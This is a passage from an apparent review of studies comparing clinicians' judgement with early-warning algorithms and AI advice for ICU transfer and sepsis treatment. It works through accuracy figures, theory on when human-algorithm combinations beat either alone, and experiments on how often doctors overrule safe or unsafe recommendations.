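The clinicians and the combined rule gave only yes-or-no answers, while the model's 0.77 comes from its full range of risk values, which also rank patients within the flagged and unflagged groups. Reducing the model to yes-or-no alarms makes the comparison fairer. The figures below are calculated from the counts in the first table and differ by a point or two from the paper's medians.

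| | Patients flagged | Events caught (of 61) | Sensitivity | PPV | AUC as a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 65 | 21 | 34% | 32% | 0.65 |
| Model | 34 | 15 | 24% | 43% | 0.61 |
| Either | 88 | 29 | 47% | 33% | 0.70 |

Compared on equal terms, clinicians and the model together did best, and the model alone did slightly worse than the clinicians alone. The model's alarms were more often right, but it raised only about half as many as the clinicians did.

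This still does not prove that the two should work together. Flagging a patient when either the clinicians or the model do so can never lower sensitivity, because it only adds flags, so the test is how many of the added flags are right. The model added 23 patients to those the clinicians had flagged, and 34.8% of them died or went to the ICU, a slightly higher rate than among the patients the clinicians had flagged themselves. The benefit of adding the clinicians' flags to the model's is less certain. Doing so lowered the PPV from 43% to 33%, and the hospital could have gained extra sensitivity for the same loss of PPV by lowering the model's threshold.

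Verma and colleagues do not report what share of events the model would have caught if it had flagged 88 patients at the same moment. The nearest figure comes from running it over the whole stay, when it caught 60% of events at a PPV of 34%, better than the combination's 49% at 33%. The comparison is unfair because the model had many chances to raise an alarm, while each clinician's forecast came from a single day. But a hospital that bought the model would run it over the whole stay. The study is good evidence that the model could have improved these clinicians' forecasts, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts could have improved the model's. Four of the study's authors had co-invented a similar warning system, which a start-up acquired.

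### Opposite results for ICU admission and death

Verma and colleagues analyzed ICU admission and death separately and found that the model was better at predicting ICU admission, while physicians were better at predicting death. A much larger study found the reverse.

*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361,927 adult visits to a hospital emergency department in Rome between 2015 and 2024. It compared clinical judgement, measured by the urgency category a triage nurse gave each patient on arrival (reduced to three levels), with five points-based scores, including NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS. In 1.17% of visits, the patient died or entered the ICU within 24 hours. The nurses' AUC for this combined outcome was 0.872, about the same as the 0.875 of the best score, ViEWS.

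The nurses raised fewer false alarms, however. Their top category included 59.5% of the patients who died or went to the ICU, and 16.7% of the patients in that category had one of those outcomes. A ViEWS threshold of 6 caught almost the same share (59.7%), but 10.6% of the patients it flagged died or went to the ICU. It raised about 21,000 false alarms, compared with about 12,500 for the nurses.

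When each outcome was analyzed separately, the nurses predicted ICU admission better than all five scores but predicted death worse than every score except MEWS. The study's design may affect these margins. The researchers excluded patients who reached the ICU within an hour of arrival and about 30% of patients who had gone home or moved to less intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses had also measured the vital signs that the scores use, so their predictions were not independent of the scores.

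Points scores often predict ICU admission less accurately than death. *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* covers 898 patients whom rapid response teams assessed at 26 Swedish hospitals. NEWS had an AUC of 0.69 for death within 24 hours and 0.59 for unplanned ICU admission, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, a study of 1,586 emergency patients, NEWS2 predicted ICU admission slightly better (AUC 0.716) than death (0.686).

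The Toronto model differed in that Verma and colleagues had trained it on years of ICU admissions at the same hospital, so its predictions could reflect when that hospital's doctors tended to transfer patients. The wording of the question may also have put the Toronto clinicians at a disadvantage, because they gave one answer covering both death and intensive care. A doctor who flagged a dying patient for whom nobody planned intensive care would have predicted the death correctly but not the ICU outcome. This seems to have happened often, since patients in the first table flagged only by a clinician were more than twice as likely to die as to enter the ICU.

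### Interns, ward nurses and surgeons

A smaller study in Pittsburgh found no clear difference in accuracy between doctors and an algorithm. Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, asked interns (doctors in their first year of training) to estimate the percentage chance that each of their patients would deteriorate within 24 hours, and compared these estimates with the Rothman Index over 1,874 patient-days. The interns' AUC was 0.70 and the index's was 0.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two again flagged mostly different patients. Of the 396 patient-days that at least one of them rated high-risk, both flagged only 61. Patients deteriorated on 11.5% of the days both flagged, about 4% of the days only one flagged, and 1.0% of the rest.

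A statistical model that used both forecasts did better than either alone, with an AUC of 0.75 according to the paper's abstract and 0.78 according to its results section. The finding would be fragile even without that discrepancy, because the study recorded only 35 deteriorations and the researchers appear to have tested the joint model on the same 35 events they fitted it to, which usually overstates a model's accuracy. Of the 35 deteriorations, 27 were calls to the rapid response team, which any staff member could make if worried about the patient.

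In Chicago, nurses' judgement seemed to add nothing to the predictions of the eCART algorithm. In *Data vs. Intuition*, Edelson, Carey and colleagues studied 14,265 ward patients between 2019 and 2021. When a patient counted as high-risk, the nurse recorded whether the patient seemed "stable/expected" or whether staff were "managing instability". For predicting deterioration within 24 hours, eCART alone had an AUC of 0.78, the nurse's label alone had 0.56, and the two combined had 0.75.

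That drop is a reason to doubt the method before doubting the nurses, because a well-fitted model can give a useless input almost no weight, so adding one should do little harm. A bigger problem is that nurses recorded the label only for patients already considered high-risk, so they could not flag patients the score had missed, for whom their opinion would be most useful. The label did carry some information, since 12.1% of the "managing instability" patients deteriorated during their stay, compared with 7.0% of the others. The study shows that a two-category label is not much use when it is collected after the patient has already attracted attention. The paper suggests that future studies use graded measures of intuition.

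*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on an easier question, whether an emergency patient would be admitted to hospital at all. Triage nurses at six New York hospitals answered yes or no for 46,912 visits and were right 81.6% of the time. The model, at its best setting, was right 86.7% of the time. Combining the nurse's prediction with the model's lowered accuracy slightly, to 86.2%. But the model's inputs already included the urgency level the nurse had assigned and the text of the triage notes, so its predictions were already based partly on the nurse's assessment.

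The result that most favours the algorithm comes from surgery, but it is also the weakest evidence. Medical Xpress' *AI outperforms clinicians' judgment in triaging postoperative patients for intensive care* (2019) is a press release about a 50-patient pilot at New York University. The researchers compared where clinicians and an algorithm would send each patient after an operation. An ICU stay counted as appropriate if the patient met any of 15 criteria, such as needing a ventilator for more than 12 hours. The algorithm was right for 41 patients (82%), surgeons for 35, intensivists for 32 and anaesthesiologists for 29.

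The other rates in the release imply the counts behind these figures. Nine of the 50 patients met a criterion. The algorithm sent six patients to the ICU, only three of whom were among the nine. It was right for 41 of the 50 patients, the same number as a rule that sent nobody to the ICU. The surgeons found four of the nine but sent ten patients to the ICU unnecessarily, compared with the algorithm's three. Whether the surgeons did worse depends on how bad missing a patient is compared with wasting a bed, and the percentage of correct decisions treats the two errors as equal.

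### Forecasting one's own decisions

A doctor who predicts that a patient will go to the ICU may also be the person who sends him there. For example, two wards might each have 100 patients, ten of whom will need organ support. A cautious doctor on the first ward transfers those ten and 20 others, while the doctor on the second transfers only the ten. If asked that morning who will go to the ICU, both doctors can answer almost perfectly, because each is describing her own plans. An algorithm that identified exactly the ten patients in need on each ward would have a perfect record on the second ward, but on the first it would appear to miss 20 of the 30 transfers, even though those 20 were unnecessary.

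The triage nurses in Rome did not decide who went to the ICU, but Bonadia and colleagues think that triage may still have influenced the outcome. An urgent category can directly affect later decisions, and experienced nurses learn what their department's doctors tend to do. Another explanation the researchers offer is that triage nurses look for patients whom quick treatment would help, and a nurse who is good at this will predict ICU admission better than deaths that nobody could have prevented. On that view, the nurses' lead on ICU admission reflects the skill that a transfer decision needs. Both explanations predict the same pattern of results, so the Rome data cannot distinguish them, and both may be partly true.

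Clinicians can also make their forecasts wrong by acting on them. Arnold and colleagues point out that an intern who thinks a patient is in danger will try to prevent the deterioration, and if she succeeds, her forecast counts as a false alarm. Treatment creates the same problem in training data, but here it makes the clinician look less accurate. The two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large either is.

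Deaths depend less on a clinician's choices, but still do in part. A doctor who knows that the family has agreed to stop life support can confidently predict the patient's death. Such knowledge may be one reason the Toronto physicians predicted deaths better than the model did.

### Yes-or-no answers and unequal scores

The Rome figures also show how much AUC can fall when clinicians' answers are grouped into fewer categories. With three categories, the nurses' AUC was 0.872. Merging the top two would lower it to about 0.79, and merging the bottom two would lower it to 0.78, although the nurses' opinions of the patients would be the same. Either drop is more than half the size of the gap between model and clinicians in Toronto. The New York gap also shrinks if the model is limited to yes-or-no answers, as the nurses were. The model's AUC was 0.894, and the nurses' answers work out at 0.75.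 At the threshold that Nover and colleagues used for their main comparison, the model's yes-or-no AUC would be about 0.80.

Clinicians who give percentages tend to look better. In *Admission to intensive care can be reliably predicted using only clinical judgment*, Brabrand (2015) asked staff at a Danish medical admission unit to estimate each new patient's chance of ICU admission, from 0 to 100%. The AUC was 0.865 for nurses, 0.789 for physicians and 0.809 for NEWS, and the differences were not significant. The clinicians' percentages also matched the actual rates of ICU admission better than NEWS did. But nurses assessed only 65% of the 2,769 admissions and physicians only 26%, so the three AUCs come from partly different groups of patients. Some of the clinicians may also have been predicting their own decisions about ICU admission.

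The choice of algorithm matters about as much as the form of the answer. Had Verma and colleagues tested only NEWS, they would have concluded that clinicians were far better than the algorithm. The AUC gap between the best and worst of the six scores that Edelson and colleagues compared at Yale was larger than the gap between the model and the clinicians in Toronto. The Rome study, though large, therefore provides evidence about points charts but little evidence about modern trained models.

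Some algorithms also rely on a good deal of clinical judgement. The Rothman Index uses nurses' written assessments as well as vital signs and laboratory results. If a hospital replaced nurses' judgement with the index and nurses then stopped writing careful assessments, the index would probably become less accurate.

### What a fair test would measure

Death is a poor guide to who needs the ICU, even though it seems the most objective outcome, because mortality counts deaths that occurred despite treatment, some of them inevitable, and leaves out every patient whom treatment saved (Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*). A forecast of death may also give a doctor little to act on. The Dutch MARS-ED trial tested a score that uses age, sex and blood results to predict death within 31 days, according to *Machine learning for risk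 stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score was at least as accurate as clinicians' intuition, yet treatment plans changed for only one of the 644 patients in the group whose doctors used it.

ICU admission has the opposite fault, since it depends on doctors' habits and the supply of beds. Shimauchi, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of prediction models for ICU-level intervention*, avoid part of the problem by measuring whether doctors started organ support, such as a ventilator or drugs to maintain blood pressure, within 24 hours, regardless of where the patient was treated. They studied 533 ward patients in Tokyo for whom staff had called an emergency team, and 303 of them received organ support. This outcome does not require a free ICU bed, but like F-WIN's it still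 depends on doctors' decisions. Of the 230 patients who received no organ support, 27 died within 14 days, and the study's outcome can't be used to determine whether any of them should have had it.

The method that Goodacre and colleagues used for emergency patients would suit the transfer question best. Nine emergency specialists listed 34 treatments likely to be urgent. Research nurses then searched the records of 4,000 patients for possible cases, and two experts independently judged whether each patient had needed urgent treatment, including treatment the hospital should have given but did not. The experts rarely disagreed. After exclusions, 164 of 3,990 patients had needed urgent treatment, and just under half of those had a NEWS2 of 4 or less. Many of these low-scoring patients needed emergency surgery or had open fractures, conditions that a doctor can often recognise while the vital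 signs are still nearly normal.

For ICU transfer, the experts would judge whether the patient needed, within 24 hours, care that the ward could not provide. They would not see the clinician's forecast or the algorithm's. Like the physicians who reviewed records for Pulick and colleagues, they would know how the case turned out, but any resulting bias would affect the assessment of both forecasts alike.

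Clinicians should give their forecasts as percentages before they see the algorithm's score, and researchers should compare the clinicians and the algorithm when each flags the same number of patients. Some forecasts should come from clinicians who examine the patient but have no part in the transfer decision. If their forecasts of ICU admission were much less accurate than the treating team's, that would suggest the team had been predicting its own plans, although some of the gap could arise because the team has known the patient longer.

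No study described here meets all these conditions, partly because such a study would take a lot of work. At St. Michael's, only 31 of the 960 stays included an ICU admission. At that rate, researchers would have to question clinicians about more than 6,000 stays to collect 200 with an ICU admission.

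## When clinician and algorithm together beat either alone

In Toronto, the clinicians and the model mostly flagged different patients, so a hospital might do better with both than with either alone. Researchers call this complementarity when it happens. But someone still has to turn the two opinions into one decision, and a clinician who does this badly can ignore the better opinion. If the two together do no better than the algorithm alone, the hospital can't justify giving clinicians final authority on grounds of accuracy.

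### What counts as beating both

The definition starts from loss, a number that measures how bad an error is, with 0 for a perfect decision. For ICU transfers, a hospital might count 1 for an unnecessary transfer and 5 for leaving a patient on the ward who needed to move. Let H be the clinician's average loss when she decides unaided, A the algorithm's average loss alone, and C the average loss when she decides after seeing the algorithm's output. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, define complementarity as

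C < min(A, H),

which means that the combined loss is lower than the smaller of the two separate losses.

The weaker result, C < H, means only that the advice improved the clinician. If A is lower than C, the hospital would have done better to follow the algorithm without consulting her.

The answer can also depend on how the hospital weighs errors. On the Toronto counts, flagging every patient flagged by either the clinician or the model gives the lowest loss only if a missed patient is at least about three times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed patient is only twice as bad, the model alone gives the lowest loss.

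### Same averages, different results

Donahue and colleagues give an example in which a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Working alone, she is off by 0.75 of a grade on average, and the algorithm by 0.5. The patients fall into two equally common types. The weight in the table is the share of her final answer that comes from her own judgement, and the rest comes from the algorithm.

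| Scenario | Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts the worse judge | Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.79** |
| She trusts the better judge, and the two differ a little | Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
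| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.53** |
| She trusts the better judge, and the two differ a lot | Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.45** |

The doctor's average loss is 0.75 alone, and the algorithm's is 0.5. If the doctor relies on herself for the patients she judges badly, her loss with the algorithm's advice is 0.79, worse than either alone. If she leans towards the better judge, her loss falls to 0.53, which is still worse than the algorithm alone. With the same weights and the same two averages, her loss drops to 0.45, better than either alone, when each is much better than the other on one type of patient.

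The arithmetic is simpler when written as

C = A + average of w × (h − a),

where h and a are the doctor's and the algorithm's losses on a given type of patient and w is the weight on the doctor. Because the algorithm is better on average, complementarity requires the last term to be negative. In other words, what the doctor saves on patients she judges better must outweigh what she costs on the others. When the two differ only a little, she would have to give the better judge more than 81% of the weight each time. When they differ a lot, 68% is enough.

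### When complementarity is impossible

Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible if the doctor gives her own view the same weight for every patient. Splitting the difference every time produces a loss between 0.5 and 0.75. Complementarity is also impossible under any rule that is convex in the two losses, such as one that always incurs the larger one. It is likewise impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of patient, or if each party's loss is constant across all types.

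When the algorithm has the lower average loss, the exact condition is

(H − A) × average weight on the doctor < covariance(weight on the doctor, algorithm's relative weakness).

The algorithm's relative weakness on a type of patient is how far its loss exceeds its own average, minus how far the doctor's loss exceeds hers. The covariance is large when the doctor relies most on her own judgment for patients on whom the algorithm is relatively weak. The larger the algorithm's overall lead, the better she must be at recognising those patients for the two together to beat the algorithm alone.

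The doctor and the algorithm together can beat either alone even when both find the same patients difficult. In another example, both do worse on the same type of patient (the doctor's losses are 1.48 and 0.02, the algorithm's 0.53 and 0.47), and the combined loss is again 0.45.

Donahue and colleagues prove, however, that complementarity can never lower the loss for every type of patient compared with the doctor alone. In the example that reaches 0.45, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If these were frail older patients, the hospital's average would improve while they fared worse.

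These proofs assume that the combined loss on each type of patient lies between the clinician's loss and the algorithm's. On a ward, the combined loss can be lower than either. A high score may prompt a doctor to re-examine a patient and find an infection that neither she nor the algorithm had identified. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also points out that a team can choose an answer neither party proposed. If the algorithm recommends the ICU and the doctor had planned to keep the patient on the ward, she might settle on a high-dependency bed.

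### Settling disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse decisions that are simply right or wrong. They show that complementarity depends on each party's errors being corrected by the other. Suppose a clinician and an algorithm each judge 1,000 patients, with these invented results:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
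|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 800 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 110 | 30 |

The algorithm alone decides correctly for 910 patients and the clinician alone for 860. They disagree on 170 patients, and the algorithm is right in 110 of those cases. If the final decision follows both whenever they agree, the clinician must decide more than 110 of the disagreements correctly, or about 65%, to do better than the algorithm alone. Deciding the disagreements by coin toss would give 885 correct decisions in total on average, and deciding them all correctly would give 970.

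A better algorithm makes her task harder. If it were right in 160 of the 170 disagreements, she would have to settle more than 94% of them correctly to add anything. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which clinicians may correct an algorithm less when it is much stronger than they are. They also found that the pair can still do better than either alone despite some automation bias, the tendency to accept an algorithm's wrong answers, as long as the clinician and algorithm err on different patients.

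### Where a gain could come from

The most obvious advantage of combining clinician and algorithm is that the clinician may have information the algorithm lacks. A nurse may see that a man's skin has turned grey and clammy while his recorded vital signs are still normal. An algorithm that receives only the vital signs cannot distinguish him from a healthy-looking man with the same readings.

Clinicians and algorithms can also make mistakes on different patients when they have the same record. If a blood result worsens slightly each day and a different doctor sees it each time, a model's risk estimate may rise without any of the doctors becoming worried. In another case, a doctor may realise from the record that a patient's pulse is fast because the patient has just inhaled a drug that speeds up the heart, while a points score counts the fast pulse as a danger sign.

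Combining clinical judgment with an algorithm's score helps only if the clinician knows which to trust for a given patient. If the wife of a man with chronic lung disease says he always breathes this fast, the clinician has a reason to discount a high score. But a clinician who has just come on shift and knows only what is in a patient's chart has little reason to prefer her first impression to the algorithm's estimate.

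The clearest case for letting a doctor override the algorithm is a patient who has refused intensive care. Even if the score is right about her risk of dying, moving her would be wrong. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists different objectives and different information among the possible sources of complementarity. Here, the algorithm predicts death, while the doctor also considers what the patient wants. If the hospital recorded refusals in a form the algorithm could use, the doctor would lose this advantage.

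### A test for private information

Clinicians often say that they know things the record doesn't contain. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a way to check, even when an algorithm is more accurate than the clinicians overall. The idea is that if doctors used only the recorded data, their decisions about two patients with identical records would be interchangeable. The test has four steps:

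1. Pair patients whose recorded data are identical or as similar as possible.
2. Count how many of the doctors' actual decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two patients' decisions while leaving their outcomes alone. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times and calculate how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

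If shuffled decisions almost never do as well, the doctors must have been distinguishing between patients who look alike in the data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The recorded data were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient had fainted. Admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as wrong if they died or had to return to hospital within 30 days.

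The researchers formed 1,808 pairs, of which 1,543 matched exactly on all nine inputs. Swapping the decisions would have increased errors in 66 pairs and reduced them in four. It would have made no difference in the others, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well as the doctors' real decisions. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, all exact matches, swapping would have increased errors in 42 and reduced them in two.

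This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something that wasn't among the nine inputs. They may have known, for example, whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include blood thinner use, and the hospital's records may not either.

The advantage was small, though. Shuffling would have added an average of 62 errors among 3,616 patients, or 1.7 percentage points. The test also doesn't show that the doctors used their information well. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients, but would have missed 2% of those who needed admission, while the doctors missed 1%. A threshold of 7 would have been correct for 79% but missed 27% of those who needed admission, which few hospitals would accept.

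The test shows only that no algorithm could match the doctors using those nine inputs. The score also sorts laboratory results into bands, so two patients with the same inputs may have had different haemoglobin levels that the doctor could see. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other ways of defining the inputs, but a model that also received the patient's drug list and the nurses' notes might still close much of the gap.

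A follow-up study of the same patients shows how hard it can be to turn doctors' private information into better predictions. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could no longer separate high risk from low. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But adding them to the predictions for 724 patients held back for testing reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors' judgement helped much more in some groups than in others.

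The test would need changes for ICU transfers because it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, and moving a patient to the ICU may save her life. In the bleeding study, a specialist usually decided on the urgent procedure, so the emergency doctor's decision was less likely to determine the outcome. For ICU transfers, researchers could swap clinicians' forecasts, such as those from Toronto, between patients to whom the model gave the same risk. The Toronto results already suggest that clinicians notice risks the model misses, since patients flagged only by a clinician died or went to the ICU far more often than those whom nobody flagged. Some of that gap could come from differences in the model's risk estimates below its alarm threshold.

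### How often the combination wins

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementarity.

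In the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the combination on average beat both people and the AI when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed.

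For ICU transfers, it is therefore important to know whether clinicians or algorithms do better alone, and direct comparisons have not settled that. The experiments also differ from a ward in ways that could matter. A person and an AI looking at the same photograph of a bird have the same information, whereas a nurse can see and talk to the patient. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Requiring the combination to beat the better of the two alone is also slightly too demanding when person and AI perform similarly, because chance tends to inflate the higher score.

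A larger update found much the same pattern for generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the update provides little evidence about early warning scores.

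Recent clinical results mostly fit the pattern. *RareLens* (2026) reports a test of a language-model system for rare diseases, in which physicians alone fully succeeded in 0.8% of cases, physicians with the system in 10.0%, and the system alone in 21.3%. Always choosing the better of the physicians' and the system's answers would have succeeded in at most 22.1% of cases, so there was almost no room for a combination to beat the system alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. Both studies tested diagnosis from written cases or records, where clinicians have less private information than they would at the bedside.

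Work outside medicine shows that people and AI together can beat either alone, but that this is hard to achieve. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested people and AI on 3,957 items. The AI judged 65.3% of the items correctly, and always choosing whichever answer was correct, the person's or the AI's, would have raised this to 78.0%. However, none of the methods tested consistently improved results across tasks.

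### Using clinicians' judgement as an input

A clinician can enter her own estimate of the patient's risk into an algorithm that has learned from past cases how much weight to give it. A hospital could then benefit from information only she has while leaving the final decision to the algorithm, so evidence that the two do better together does not by itself settle who should decide.

Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, built a model of this kind at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They call it a centaur, after a style of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. They had records of 1,537 transplants but only 125 risk estimates, which 38 clinicians had made for 83 patients. To approximate clinicians' estimates for the other patients, they fitted a simple formula to the existing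 ones, using six recorded facts such as age, body mass index and average blood sugar. They then added the formula's output to the algorithm's inputs.

The formula alone had an AUC of 0.571, the algorithm 0.840 and the centaur 0.864. Dean and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' judgement added information the algorithm lacked. That is hard to accept, because the clinicians saw the same data as the algorithm, and the formula uses only facts the algorithm already had. The formula may have helped by giving the algorithm a useful combination of those facts that is hard to find in a small dataset. Some of the gain could also be chance, since each test set had only about 384 patients.

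The same survey measured the effect of advice more directly. After the clinicians saw the algorithm's prediction, their AUC rose from 0.550 to 0.612, still far below the algorithm's. The transplant specialists' AUC rose from 0.648 to 0.877, which would be above the algorithm's overall figure, but there were only 12 of them and they assessed a small subset of the patients.

Adding clinicians' actual forecasts to models seemed to help in Pittsburgh but not in Chicago or New York, where nurses could choose between only two answers.

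## What happens when clinicians can overrule the algorithm

A clinician who can overrule the algorithm can protect a patient from a bad recommendation but can also reject a good one. The closest studies of how often each happens involved advice on drug doses for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Letting clinicians overrule the algorithm also affects what it should recommend, because a plan that works when staff follow all of it may fail when they follow half.

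### Unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) brought 38 intensive care doctors one at a time into a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose a rate of fluid and a dose of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

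The researchers, not an AI, had written the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. One unsafe recommendation would have sharply increased the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors let the advice through and asked for a second opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, doctors stopped about 63, let about seven through while asking for a second opinion, and let about six through with no further check.

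On a real ward, the safe recommendations that doctors stop may matter just as much as the unsafe ones they stop. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, so about 63 of the doctors' 107 stops were correct, but no hospital would knowingly buy a system that bad. If 50 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so nearly seven in eight stops would reject a safe recommendation. That does no harm if the doctors' own choices are just as good, but the study did not measure whether they were.

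Unsafe advice mainly made doctors seek a second opinion more often. They asked for one in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe recommendation and in 36% after a safe one. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care asked in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. Asking is sensible, but it protects the patient only if a senior colleague is available.

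Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. The doctors did not look more at the explanations on that screen, or go back more often to the chart or the monitor. They may simply have compared the recommendation with the dose they had already chosen. If so, they would catch a wildly wrong dose but could easily miss a wrong dose that looked reasonable.

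For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had stopped the recommendation but gave in and let it through. The other 36 did not change their decisions. Some of them had presumably let it through already, so the nurse persuaded slightly more than 5% of those who had resisted. Two people are too few for a reliable rate, and a consultant might have persuaded more.

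Doctors who refused to let the machine act could still be influenced by its advice. They changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. The researchers found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far doctors moved their doses towards the recommended ones. Vasopressor doses moved an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but fluid rates moved less after unsafe advice.

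The 83% is probably higher than it would be on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, and the doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the AI on current patients. Whether a dose counted as safe or unsafe was also partly a matter of opinion. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports 93% agreement with the ratings when other doctors tried the cases.

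### Following part of the advice

Clinicians were less receptive to a real algorithm. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a retrained version of the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis model, with 24 American ICU clinicians. Eighteen were physicians and six were advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. The model assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for the next four hours, based on which treatments were associated with survival in past patient records.

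Thinking aloud as they worked, participants each chose treatments for four patients from a hospital database, one without the model's advice and three with it. The researchers had picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done. Participants chose the same treatment as the model 33% of the time when they could not see its recommendation and about 42% of the time when they could. Explanations made the advice seem more useful but did not make participants follow it more often.

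| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took one part and rejected or postponed another |
| Consider | 3 | Took all of it or none of it, depending on the patient |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

The researchers judged that the advice had no effect on 45 of 72 decisions, completely changed 12 to match the model, and had a partial effect on the other 15. In one of those 15, a physician wanted to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A doctor could easily respond to a transfer recommendation in the same way, agreeing in principle but leaving the patient on the ward for now. The patient's outcome would then depend on whether anyone revisited the decision, and the algorithm's developers may never have tested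 a plan to wait.

Participants had some good reasons for rejecting the advice. Eleven said they would next examine the patient, for instance by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model had no information from such examinations. It also recommended very small amounts of fluid, and one participant compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

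Participants also gave reasons for refusing the model's recommendations that would apply to any algorithm, however good. Eight expected the model to repeat the treatment guidelines. Five, mostly experienced clinicians, judged it by whether it agreed with their own practice. A clinician who trusts an algorithm only when it agrees with her cannot learn from it. Nobody knows which of the model's recommendations were right, so we can't tell from the study which refusals were justified.

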